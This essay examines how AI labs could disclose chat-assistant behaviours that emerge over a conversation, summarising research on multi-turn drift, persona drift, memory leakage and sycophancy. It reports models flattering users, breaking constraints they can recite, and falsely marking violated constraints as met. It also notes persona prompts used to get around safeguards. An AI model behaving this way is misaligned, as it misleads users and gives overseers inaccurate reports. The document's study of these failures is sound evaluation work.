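# How AI labs should disclose behavior that appears only over the course of an interaction

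## What are interaction-level tendencies, and where can a lab disclose them?

An interaction-level tendency is a behavior of an AI chat assistant whose probability depends on the history of the interaction as well as the latest request. For example, an assistant has such a tendency if it judges a business plan soberly when a stranger sends it in a first message, but praises the same plan after an hour of friendly talk. Neither a person who tries the assistant once nor a tester who sends one prompt at a time will notice the tendency. This makes it hard to cover in the documents in which AI companies, or labs, describe their models to the public.

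### What the model reads

Suppose Ana wants to open a bakery and spends an evening discussing it with a chat assistant. She asks about ovens, then rents, then hiring. Each of her messages, with the model's reply, is one turn. After thirty turns, she pastes in her budget and asks whether it is realistic.

The assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece as a continuation of the text it receives. The model keeps no memory of the conversation between messages, so each time Ana sends one, the software passes the model the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits, and the model writes its next reply from that. All the text the model receives for a reply is called the context. It includes Ana's messages, the model's earlier replies, and some other material that Ana didn't type.

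Part of that material is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the lab or a developer places before the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains on its documentation page *System prompts* that Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviors. Another part can come from a memory feature, which stores information about a user and supplies it in later conversations. If Ana mentioned in March that she had once lost her savings in a café, the assistant may receive that fact again in June. The prompt published in the Chinese edition of *System prompts* lists searching past chats and generating memory from them among the functions that users can switch on and off.

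Ana might also use the same model in another product, such as a planning app for small businesses. The app's developer reaches the model through an API, the interface for building products on it, and usually writes a separate system prompt. Anthropic's updates to the prompt in its own apps do not apply to the API.

So to know what Ana is talking to, you need to know the configuration as well as the model's name. The configuration is the exact combination of model version, system prompt, memory setting and safeguards. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a newsletter article, lists other parts that a deployed system may include, such as external tools, content filters and a router that chooses between models. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), on an image generator, notes that outside testers used both the API and ChatGPT, which sometimes had different safeguards and could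 therefore produce different results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two products as "two configurations" of one model, with different levels of safeguards.

### A definition

Let x be Ana's last message, including the budget. Let c be the configuration, including whether memory is switched on. Let h be the history specific to Ana before x, which consists of the earlier turns and the contents of any stored memories that the product supplied. Let b be a behavior that a reader could check for, such as approving the budget without noticing that it leaves out rent. Then P(b | x, h, c) is the probability of that behavior given the message, history and configuration. It has to be a probability because models normally pick their words with some randomness, so the same context can lead to different replies.

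The model has an interaction-level tendency toward b if this probability is not constant in h. In other words, with x and c held fixed, there are two histories h₁ and h₂ for which

P(b | x, h₁, c) ≠ P(b | x, h₂, c).

In a hypothetical test, the model overlooks the missing rent in 5 of 100 fresh chats and in 40 of 100 chats that open with thirty warm turns about the bakery. The request is the same in both cases, so the earlier turns caused the difference.

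Taken literally, the definition covers much good behavior. If Ana said at turn 12 that her uncle owns the building and charges her nothing, the model should stop asking about rent. The formula only shows where the conversation history affects the answer, so someone still has to judge whether it should have. The question of disclosure arises when the history should not have affected the answer, or when it moved the answer against the user's interests.

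To Ana, two other kinds of problem look similar to an interaction-level tendency. The first is an error that doesn't depend on the conversation. A model that gets the sales tax on bread wrong will get it wrong for anyone who asks, whether in the first reply or the thirtieth. The probability of the error is high even when the history h is empty, so a single-turn test, with one prompt and one reply, will find it. The second is a one-off incident, such as the model once answering Ana in Portuguese for no visible reason. This is a single draw from a distribution, so she can learn almost nothing from it about how often the model does this or whether the preceding conversation contributed. Establishing a tendency requires repeated trials, both with the history and without it.

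Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran an experiment close to this definition. They took finished conversations in which five models had received a task in pieces over several turns. They kept every user message, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Over 2,973 such replays, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect was uneven. They also selected 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task given all at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing.

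Some conversations chosen because they went badly would improve if they were simply run again. Li and colleagues checked for this on a subset with one model, Qwen3-14B, and found that editing the history improved results more than rerunning the conversation did. The tasks were ones such as arithmetic, code and database queries, so the result does not show that a model becomes more flattering to Ana. A replay also does not capture how Ana would have changed her messages if she had read different replies. The experiment does show that the model's own words belong in h, so a tester who looks only at what users type will miss part of the cause.

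### Four kinds

Drift is a change in behavior as a conversation gets longer, such as becoming less critical of Ana's figures by the thirtieth turn. Persona drift is movement away from the character set by the lab's training or the system prompt, as when a dry financial adviser is cheering the user on by the end of the conversation. A memory side effect occurs when stored information changes an answer it should not affect, as when the note about the failed café makes the model's advice on where Ana's daughter should study more pessimistic. Priming occurs when earlier content in the context influences a later answer for which it should not matter. For example, Ana might paste in a glowing magazine piece about a baker and then get a rosier estimate of how many new bakeries survive.

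These categories overlap, since persona drift often appears as interactions get longer and a retrieved memory is also earlier content. The classification still helps testers decide what to vary for each kind: the number of turns, the role the model is playing, the contents of the memory store, or one particular passage.

### What "known" can mean

A lab can disclose only the tendencies it knows about, and it can get evidence of a tendency in at least four ways. For disclosure purposes, a tendency counts as known once the lab has evidence from any of them.

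The cleanest evidence comes from the lab's own tests, where staff choose the interaction history and the configuration and can repeat the run. Monitoring real use shows what happens outside the lab, usually with less control over causes. OpenAI analyzed more than 100,000 requests from an early trial of DALL·E 3 and found about 3,500 images containing public figures, including some whom users had not requested by name. It then extended its safeguards. Repeated user reports can reveal problems that no tester thought to look for, but they are a poor guide to how often those problems occur, since satisfied users seldom write in.

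The fourth is outside research, which has informed a system card before. In a footnote to its 2023 *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI listed a tendency to "repeat back a dialog user's preferred answer" among the model's possible biases. This is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The footnote cites a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues for the claim that this tendency can worsen as models grow, but it gives no rate for GPT-4 itself. So a lab may know of a tendency in models generally without having a rate for the model it is about to release.

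Different kinds of evidence call for different wording. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) makes the general point about release documents: a benchmark score supports a limited claim about a specified task, while a failure that a tester provoked by hand shows that a weakness exists but not how general it is.

### From two pages to three hundred

The system card descends from the model card, a much shorter document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. They objected that systematic errors came to light only after companies had put models into use and the people affected had spoken up. They cite Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student whose face commercial recognition systems failed to detect. A model card would state the model's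 intended and out-of-scope uses, how its makers tested it and on what data, and how results vary across groups of people and conditions of use. The intended readers ranged from software developers and policymakers to people affected by a model's output.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrated the model card format with a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. Both take one input and return one result, so neither has a conversation history. The format asks for performance broken down by relevant "factors", such as lighting or skin type, and a lab could also treat the number of turns or the memory setting as a factor.

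The word "system" came in a few years later with Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), which argued that a model card gives an incomplete picture because a product usually combines several models with other software, and the same model can serve different purposes in different products. Meta's pilot card covered how Instagram ranks posts in the feed. That system already depended on each person's history and settings, and Meta conceded that a single card might not be equally relevant to every reader.

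NTIA's *AI System Disclosures*, a US government page, reports that in the early chatbot period Google had published a model card for its language model PaLM 2 but no comparable document for Bard, the chat service that ran on it. This gap shows why the distinction matters to someone like Ana, since Bard was what people used.

OpenAI credited both the model card and Meta's version as inspirations for its GPT-4 card, and extended the analysis to usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the length of that card as 60 pages. Cards have since grown longer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card that Anthropic released in June 2026, counts 319 pages and acknowledges skipping parts of them. The table of contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that November's card, runs from biological threats and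 cyberattacks through honesty and sandbox escapes to the welfare of the model.

No standard sets what a system card must contain or what it must be called. Samadi notes that Google DeepMind tends to publish similar material as a "model card". A card can also change after release. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, and some of the corrections were to figures labeled with the wrong model's name.

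### The other channels

Ana is unlikely to open a 319-page PDF before asking about her budget. Labs have other ways to reach her and people who would never use the chat app.

| Channel | Main readers | What it usually carries |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Safety researchers, policymakers, journalists, business customers | Tests, risks and safeguards at release |
| Release notes | Developers and regular users | Dated changes to models and features |
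| Developer guides | People building on the API | Instructions, limits, advice on writing prompts |
| Blog posts | The press, customers, the general public | Launches, research findings, accounts of incidents |
| In-product notices | The person in the conversation | A sentence or two at the moment of use |
| Reports to regulators | Officials | Whatever a law or an agency requires, not always in public |

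A lab may split one channel among several audiences. Anthropic's *Release Notes* links to separate updates for the API, the Claude apps and the system prompts. A June 2, 2026, entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* describes a new setting for developers that caps the length of one tool's output, which is of no use to Ana. A launch post has more readers and other purposes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) has a section on safety and alignment after sections on performance and on science and engineering, and it also announces a lower price.

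Published system prompts are unusual on this list because the lab writes them for the model. When Anthropic began releasing its prompts in August 2024, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the step, saying that they can work a little like documentation the companies never thought to publish elsewhere (Willison, 2024). They give only a limited view, because for current models Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

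The channel determines who can act on a disclosure. A developer who learns from a guide that the model grows less critical over long chats can restart the conversation every twenty turns, or test the app for the problem. A researcher can try to reproduce a figure from a system card. Ana can paste her budget into a fresh chat and compare the answers, but only if somebody tells her that they may differ. Of the six channels in the table, she would see only the in-product notice without leaving the conversation, and it has the least room to explain under what conditions the tendency appears.

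## How does a model's behavior change over a long conversation?

When researchers followed models turn by turn, much of the change in behavior came in the first few turns, and what the user typed often mattered more than the length of the conversation. A notice that answers may get worse in long chats would therefore be only partly right. Models also differ a great deal, so a warning that fits one can be wrong for another.

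### A task that arrives in pieces

The best-known experiment tests how well models complete tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests of coding, database queries, commands to software tools, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and split each into pieces called shards. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he builds 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the first message asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give the numbers one at a time. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn.

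Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each of three forms: the original instruction, the instruction reworded as smaller pieces ("shards") and given over several turns, and all the shards listed in one message. The list was included to check whether the rewording itself lowered scores. It had little effect, as the models' average score with the list was 95.1% of their score with the original instruction. When the shards came over several turns, the average score fell by 39%.

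An average can fall because a model's best work gets worse or because its work becomes more erratic. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues took the ten scores S that a model got on one instruction and defined aptitude A as their 90th percentile, and unreliability U as the distance from there down to the 10th:

A = P₉₀(S), U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S).

Aptitude fell by 16% on average from the one-message version to the multi-turn version, and unreliability rose by 112%. On a good run, the models could still do most of what they had done in the one-message version. But scores for good and bad runs of the same instruction now differed by about 50 points out of 100, so Ana could send the same messages on two evenings and get a sound budget on only one.

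The number of turns hardly mattered. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight shards, and performance had already dropped at two. The transcripts suggest this happened because models offered complete answers before they had the facts, filled the gaps with guesses, and then built on their own earlier attempts. That fits the replay experiment described earlier, in which changing one of a model's past replies sometimes corrected the final answer.

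Another comparison nearly holds the last message fixed while varying the history. In some conversations, the last message restated all the shards. GPT-4o scored 76.6 across four tasks in these conversations, compared with 90.9 when a similar list opened a fresh chat. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by about 14 points.

The models in the original experiment are now old; the strongest were GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) repeated four of the tasks with newer models and still found a large fall in performance. GPT-5.2 fell from above 90% to 48.5%. The original experiment had shuffled the shards, but this one put them in a logical order, so disorder doesn't explain the fall.

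They disagree with Laban and colleagues about the cause. In their view, the models are capable enough, and the trouble is a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it. Training rewards helpful answers, so it makes sense for a model to guess at a vague request, and the guess stands if the user doesn't object. Their remedy puts a second model, a "mediator", between the user and the assistant. It reads the conversation so far and writes out the request in full, following short rules drawn from earlier pairs of failed conversations and successful single messages. With the mediator, GPT-5.2 recovered to 72.6%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 53.6% to 73.9% with the mediator, but only to 56.5% with a tool that retrieved facts from the conversation.

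Forgetting is probably not the main problem. Liu and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that better training alone cannot close the gap because the user has left information out. This is harder to accept. It holds at turn two, but by the last turn the simulated user has supplied everything, and the mediator is itself a language model working from the same transcript. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) also reports closing much of the gap through training, by using a model that sees the whole request to teach a copy of itself that sees the request in pieces. Models from four families reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. They were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the result doesn't settle what would happen with the largest models. A lab could publish the size of its own gap before this disagreement is resolved.

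The effect does not appear in every task. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) used yes-or-no questions and found that the influence of conversation length on accuracy depended on the model and the kind of conversation. Most effects were neutral or helpful. The exception was Qwen2.5 in conversations with misleading content, where it became less accurate and answered "I don't know" less often as the conversation grew. Yes-or-no questions require models to piece together little information, which may be why accuracy did not generally fall.

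### Reciting a constraint and breaking it

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether a model that stops respecting something the user said at the start has lost track of it. The study uses a benchmark called DriftBench, which contains 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources or a minimum sample size. Seven models wrote a study proposal for each brief. In one condition, they wrote it in a single reply. In another, they had six turns, and the user typed only "Continue." In the pressure condition, they also had six turns, but the user kept asking for more novelty, a stronger design, or another component. The analysis uses 2,116 of the 2,146 released runs.

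After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, to restate the constraints. The question never entered the main conversation, so it could not act as a reminder. The models recited the brief almost perfectly. Another model then judged whether the final proposal obeyed it. Kruthof's "knows-but-violates" rate is the share of pressure runs in which the model restated the constraints correctly but the judge marked at least one hard constraint as stretched or broken.

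| Model | Rate with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate with GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Apart from Llama and Qwen, these are commercial models from early 2026, so the evidence is fairly recent. But a single cell of this table shouldn't be quoted as a fact about a model, because the results depend heavily on the judge. On the same proposals, one judge rated GPT-5.4 non-compliant five times as often as the other. Under the Opus judge, about nine in ten of the counted cases stretched a constraint rather than breaking it.

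The evidence for the decline itself is stronger. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence fell from 3.77 in the single-reply condition to 3.45 under pressure with Opus as judge, and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4 as judge. Human raters, who did not know which model or condition they were reading, found an outright violation in 7.7% of single-reply proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

For two of the models, Kruthof also scored every turn. Gemini Flash-Lite was non-compliant in 42.1% of runs after the first turn, 78.9% after the second and 86.8% after the fifth. GPT-5.4 never went above 21.1%. When the user only typed "Continue.", neither model showed a jump at turn two. So most of Flash-Lite's increase came at turn two, and the user's requests for improvements triggered it. But nearly half of its final rate was already present after the first turn, before there was any conversation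 history. A lab that published only the end-of-conversation rate would be mixing ordinary errors with behavior that develops over the interaction.

Kruthof's prompts asked for a list of constraints at the end. In 229 cases, a commercial model departed from a constraint that its list mentioned. The list marked the constraint as met in 223 of those cases and flagged the departure in none. The departures themselves may be defensible, because a user who asks for one more component may want it more than the old limit, and a model that adds it is following the latest instruction. Kruthof leaves that possibility open, but it wouldn't justify marking a broken constraint as met. If Ana first sets a €40,000 ceiling on borrowing and then keeps asking for bolder plans, the assistant may quote her ceiling correctly beneath a plan that exceeds it.

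### Losing an assigned character

Research on persona drift began with studies of whether chatbots keep following their system prompts. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as one to answer only in French or one to be full of joy. After eight rounds, the researchers returned to each point in the dialogue, replaced the user's message with a test question, and used a short program to score the answer, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. Across 200 conversations drawn from 100 system prompts, Llama-2-70B-chat gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted, though both models are now outdated.

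Their proposed cause is attention decay. When a model of this type writes the next piece of text, it gives every earlier piece a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If αₜ,ᵢ is the weight on piece i at step t, the system prompt's share is

π(t) = Σ αₜ,ᵢ, summed over the pieces of the system prompt.

In the smaller Llama-2-7B, that share stayed roughly level within a reply and dropped from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues presented this explanation as a hypothesis because they had shown only that the two declines happen together. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still lists it among the possible causes and adds that sycophancy may make the drift worse. The DriftBench result narrows the explanation, because newer models could still read and repeat their constraints. The constraints may have had less influence while the models were writing the proposal.

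### A direction inside the model

A chat model has a character even when no system prompt assigns one. By default, it is the helpful assistant its lab trained it to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that character in the internals of three open models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every piece into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and subtracting one point from another gives a direction. The researchers found a direction that corresponds to the assistant character.

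1. They had the model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, using five system prompts for each and 240 questions. That gave 1,200 answers per character.
2. A second model sorted out the answers in which the first had not really played the part.
3. For each character k, they averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave one point rₖ.
4. They did the same for answers to the same questions without a role, which gave a point a for the default assistant.
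5. They subtracted the average of the K characters from the assistant: v = a − (1/K) Σ rₖ.

The result, v, is the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on the axis is the projection ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the reply's activations. A high value means the model is operating much as it does by default, and a low value means it has moved toward some other character. A standard method for finding the direction in which a set of points varies most, applied to the characters alone, gave a similar direction. Moving activations along the axis also changes the model's behavior. When the researchers pushed them away from the assistant end, Qwen, prompted to be an economist, described being born in São Paulo.

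Lu and colleagues studied what moves a model along the axis in conversation by having frontier models play users in chats of up to 15 turns, with 100 chats for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Most of the movement came from messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, disclosed emotional distress, or asked for a particular literary voice. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model in place.

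Much of this drift is a response to the user's latest message, x in the earlier notation, and less of it is an accumulated effect of the history h. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The history still matters indirectly, because people rarely open a chat with the kind of message they send after confiding in the model for an hour. But a tester could catch part of this tendency with a single well-chosen prompt.

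Moving away from the assistant end is more a risk factor for harmful answers than a harm in itself. The team paired each of 2,750 opening turns with 440 harmful requests and found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between distance from the assistant end and harmful answers. The character the model takes on also matters. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

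The team also tried holding the models in place, which they call activation capping. With v scaled to length 1 and a floor τ, they replaced the activations at each step by

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If the projection is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. Otherwise, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the recorded values and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get around safeguards fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. In one simulated chat, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping on and the same user messages, it hedged and steered the user toward healthier behavior.

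None of the three was a frontier model, and no real users took part. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, so the lab that runs a closed model could use it, but the developer of Ana's planning app, who only has the API, could not.

### Persona drift in newer models

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found drift in long coding sessions, although coding had seemed safe in those much shorter 15-turn chats. The researchers collected 57 real sessions, mostly programming, from people who work with Claude Code or Codex CLI, tools in which a model edits files and runs commands for hours. At several points in a session, they copied the context, used the copy to ask the model a side question, such as what its favorite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler text.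 A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

On one representative session, 17 of 23 models from ten organizations lost at least 0.30 points. A typical answer after filler was that the model has no preferences, while a typical answer after the session was Python, with reasons. The drop was often there at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Shuffled text from the session, or text from an unrelated one, produced about as large a drop, so the particular history of the project was not the cause. Because the session came from Claude Code, other companies' models were reading replies they had not written.

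Ding and colleagues show that a change of manner is common in recent models and is caused by real working material, not by an equal length of filler. Some changes do little harm, such as a coding assistant saying it likes Python, but others have practical effects. After a working session, some models that were asked in a plain chat for one command and nothing else added extra text and wrote at much greater length.

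Data on long emotional conversations are more limited. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures how often GPT-5.4 shows sixteen behaviors linked to users' delusions, with up to 400 earlier messages in the context. Two of the sixteen behaviors had no data at 350 and 400 messages because none of the samples for them had that much history.

### Two models in a room

Ko and Geiping (2026) studied conversations in which no person was there to bring the models back to a task. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, they had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies began in a region common to all models and ended in one characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like.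 The pattern held when they dropped the for-and-against roles and when they repeated selected debates with new random seeds.

Then they mixed the models. Let s_A be where model A ends up with a copy of itself, s_B the same for model B, and m where A ends up after talking to B. The pull on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖².

The value α measures how far model A moves toward its partner's usual endpoint, where 0 means no movement and 1 means it moved all the way. Averaged over partners, Claude Haiku had the lowest α, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. This kind of influence did not always lead to agreement. Grok 4.1 strongly supported its assigned side throughout.

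Most of these were small or inexpensive models, several of them from 2024 and 2025, and a debate between two programs is not much like Ana's evening. The finding is more relevant to testing methods. Laban and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both used a language model to play the user, as testers commonly do. If the partner's identity shifts a model's behavior this much, some of the drift recorded in such tests is due to the simulated user. Lu and colleagues guarded against this by running their chats with three different models as the user.

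### Does it level off, and do reminders help?

It is tempting to picture drift as a slope that leads further down with every turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue against that picture. At each turn t they compared the probabilities q that a model gave to possible next words with the probabilities p that GPT-4.1 gave after the same conversation. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

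Dₜ = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)], summed over possible words y.

The study tested Qwen2 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All three models are old, and two are small. In one task, the models rewrote a passage over eight turns while the user's style requests increasingly clashed with the original rules. In the other, they played customers of a shop or an airline, so they stood in for the user rather than the assistant. In both tasks, the divergence moved up and down within a band rather than climbing steadily.

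To describe how divergence changes from turn to turn, Dongre and colleagues fitted the line Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ, where Dₜ is the divergence at turn t. They interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back toward an equilibrium at −a/b. This interpretation is too strong, because pure noise around a fixed average would give a b of about −1 without any such force, and several of their estimates are close to that. The data are evidence against divergence accumulating steadily over a handful of turns. But GPT-4.1 was reading the same conversation, so if both models had strayed from the user's goal together, the measure would have stayed flat.

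The newer studies support the most important part of the claim. Flash-Lite's adherence in DriftBench dropped at turn two and then held roughly steady, and the gap in the coding sessions was often present from the start. But Flash-Lite's adherence stabilized at a low level, with nearly nine in ten proposals stretching or breaking a constraint, and its proposals kept getting more complicated.

Reminders help, but how much depends on the model. When Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, average divergence in the customer task fell by 6–12%, and a judge's rating of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 2.7 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, however, the same model's estimated equilibrium rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. Laban and colleagues repeated all earlier information at every turn and recovered only 15–20% of the loss. When Kruthof had models go back over the brief after turns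 2 and 4, the knows-but-violates rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Recovery was most striking in the coding sessions, where nearly every model measured returned to its usual manner after one short exchange that reminded it of its role and demonstrated the expected kind of answer. However, results from placebo exchanges suggest that part of the benefit comes from the interruption itself. Before a lab advises Ana to remind the assistant of her goals periodically, it should test whether briefly changing the subject works just as well.

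## How do memory and earlier messages change later answers?

A new chat doesn't include the earlier turns, but if a memory feature is on, details from old conversations can still enter it. In tests, stored memories and a model's own earlier replies both changed later answers, sometimes for the better. The share of answers that changed ranged from almost none to nearly all, depending on the model and on how the testers chose their questions.

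### From a passing remark to a stored memory

A memory feature has to extract something from a conversation, store it, and put it in front of the model later. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the simplest common design. The product keeps a list of short statements about the user, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}, such as "User is vegetarian". When the user asks a question q in a new chat, the software places the list in the system prompt, so the model reads

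p = [M ‖ q],

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. In this design, the list is there whether the user asks about dinner or about tax.

OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* describes the more elaborate memory system that ChatGPT has since adopted. From April 2024, ChatGPT wrote separate notes during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from past chats. The version OpenAI began releasing in June 2026 builds on that process. It combines material from many conversations and revises it over time, so a trip first recorded as planned is later recorded as past.

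According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT selects which of this information is relevant to a reply. So whether Ana's remark in March affects an answer in June depends on two automatic decisions, one about what to keep and one about when to use it.

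Memory does improve some answers. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash under water. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check which parts fit together. With memory, it has the details of the user's camera, housing and flashes, and it names a suitable trigger. In its post, OpenAI sets three goals for memory: carrying useful facts forward, following preferences and staying current. But a test that only includes questions that need a memory can't show whether memories make other answers worse.

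### Who writes the notes, and how accurate are they?

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, audited ChatGPT's older system of saved notes. Eighty regular ChatGPT users used their right under European data protection law to request a copy of their data, then donated it to the study. The data contained 2,050 memory updates in 1,058 conversations, from 65 of the 80 users.

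Only 84 of the updates, or 4%, followed a message in which the user asked for one. ChatGPT started the other 96% on its own. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", so they could have missed requests phrased differently. Even if they missed four for every one they found, ChatGPT would still have started about 80% of the updates.

OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. But Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants. They labeled the entries with GPT-4o, which agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample, so the 35% figure is approximate.

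Most notes were faithful to what users had written. GPT-4o compared the notes with each user's full history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. The paper's headline figure, that 84% of memories are grounded in the user's words, is weaker evidence because it measures how many of a note's words appear somewhere in the user's text, and a false note can score well on that.

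One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That guess is probably right and does little harm. But if another user asked how bankruptcy works because a friend was going through it, ChatGPT could make the same kind of guess and record that the user was going through bankruptcy. A researcher could trace such a mistake in the older notes to the message that triggered it. Tracing it should be harder in a summary compiled from many chats, but the audit did not cover those summaries.

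### Memories in the wrong place

An accurate memory can still affect answers it shouldn't. PersistBench tests for this with 500 items, each pairing one question with a list of memories, ten on average.

Of the items, 200 test for leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. For example, a user asks for deep-sea documentaries, and the memory list mentions a near-drowning and a fear of deep water. Models warned the user about the phobia when they should have recommended films. Another 200 items test for memory-induced sycophancy. In these, the memory list contains a belief or a self-image, the question calls for an objective answer, and the model fails if it changes its answer to fit that belief or self-image. The last 100 items can't be answered well without a memory, so a model that ignores every memory will fail them.

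Pulipaka and colleagues looked for hard cases. One model proposed items, another scored how badly three test models handled them, and a search procedure developed the items that the models handled worst. The researchers then tried the best items on three further models, and people checked that the items were realistic. The results therefore show how models cope with difficult cases, not how often memory makes an answer worse in ordinary use.

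A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. For leakage and sycophancy, the main results count an item as failed if any of three attempts failed. By this measure, the median failure rate across 18 models was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. The table also includes single-attempt failure rates, which are closer to what a user asking once would see.

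| Model | Leakage: one try | Leakage: any of three | Sycophancy: one try | Sycophancy: any of three | Helpful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 36.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18.0% | 76.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5% | 17.5% | 63.0% | 82.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0% | 40.0% | 68.5% | 83.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
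| Grok 4 | 55.0% | 86.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |

Llama has a low leakage rate, but the last column shows that it also failed to make full use of a helpful memory more than half the time, so it may leak less partly because it uses memories less overall. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided most leakage and still used nearly all the helpful memories. These models are about a year old or more, and their successors may behave differently.

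To check that the memories caused the failures, the researchers took 50-item samples and swapped in memory lists from other items, keeping the questions the same. Sycophancy failure rates fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. In the earlier notation, changing h while holding x and c fixed changed the probability of the behavior.

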